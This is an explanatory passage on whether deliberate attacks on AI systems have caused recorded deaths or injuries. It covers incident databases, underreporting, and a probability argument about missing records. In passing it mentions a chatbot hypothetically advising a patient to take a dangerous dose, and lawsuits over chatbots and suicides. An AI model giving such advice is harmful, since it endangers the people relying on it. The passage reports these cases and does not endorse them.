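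### Deaths and injuries in the incident record

No publicly documented death or serious injury appears to have been traced to someone deliberately exploiting a flaw in an AI system. A self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and several families have sued chatbot companies after a relative's suicide, but those cases concern how the systems behaved in use, not outsiders taking control of them. The closest cases with real victims are the attacks on Ecovacs vacuum cleaners, which led to abuse and spying but no reported injury.

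The number of entries in an incident database is a poor measure of how many people AI has harmed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify news about AI. Its entry for the LeRobot flaw, *Critical Vulnerability in Hugging Face LeRobot AI Platform Enables Remote Code Execution* (2026), mentions a risk to physical safety but no victim. The entry belongs there because the monitor records hazards as well as incidents, but counting it as an injury would be a mistake.

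Missing reports create the opposite error. Databases that rely on news stories can include only what journalists hear about, and reports under the Cyber Resilience Act are confidential. An injury can also become public without its cause being known. If a car ran through a junction because of a sticker on a stop sign, investigators might blame an inattentive driver, particularly if someone had removed the sticker by then. A patient who took a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice might never mention the chatbot to a doctor.

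Such links emerge slowly even after ordinary cyberattacks. A criminal attack on a London pathology company in June 2024 delayed blood tests at several hospitals. Although the attack was already public knowledge, a year passed before one of the hospitals publicly confirmed that the delay had contributed to a patient's death.

A lack of recorded injuries from deliberate attacks is good evidence that few have occurred only if such injuries are likely to be recorded. Suppose each injury has a 50% chance of being recognised and entered in a public database, independently of the others. If there had been five injuries, the chance that none would appear is about 3%. If the chance of being recognised and entered is 10%, there is still about a 5% chance that none would appear after 28 injuries. Nobody knows the true figure, but it is probably higher for a humanoid robot that attacks someone in a shop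 than for a chatbot that gives one patient bad advice.

The lack of recorded cases is therefore good evidence against frequent, conspicuous attacks that maim or kill people through AI systems, but much weaker evidence against rare or disguised ones. It also reflects how few people have shared a room with a humanoid robot or let an AI model choose their medicine, so it is a poor guide to how many injuries there will be once such uses are common.
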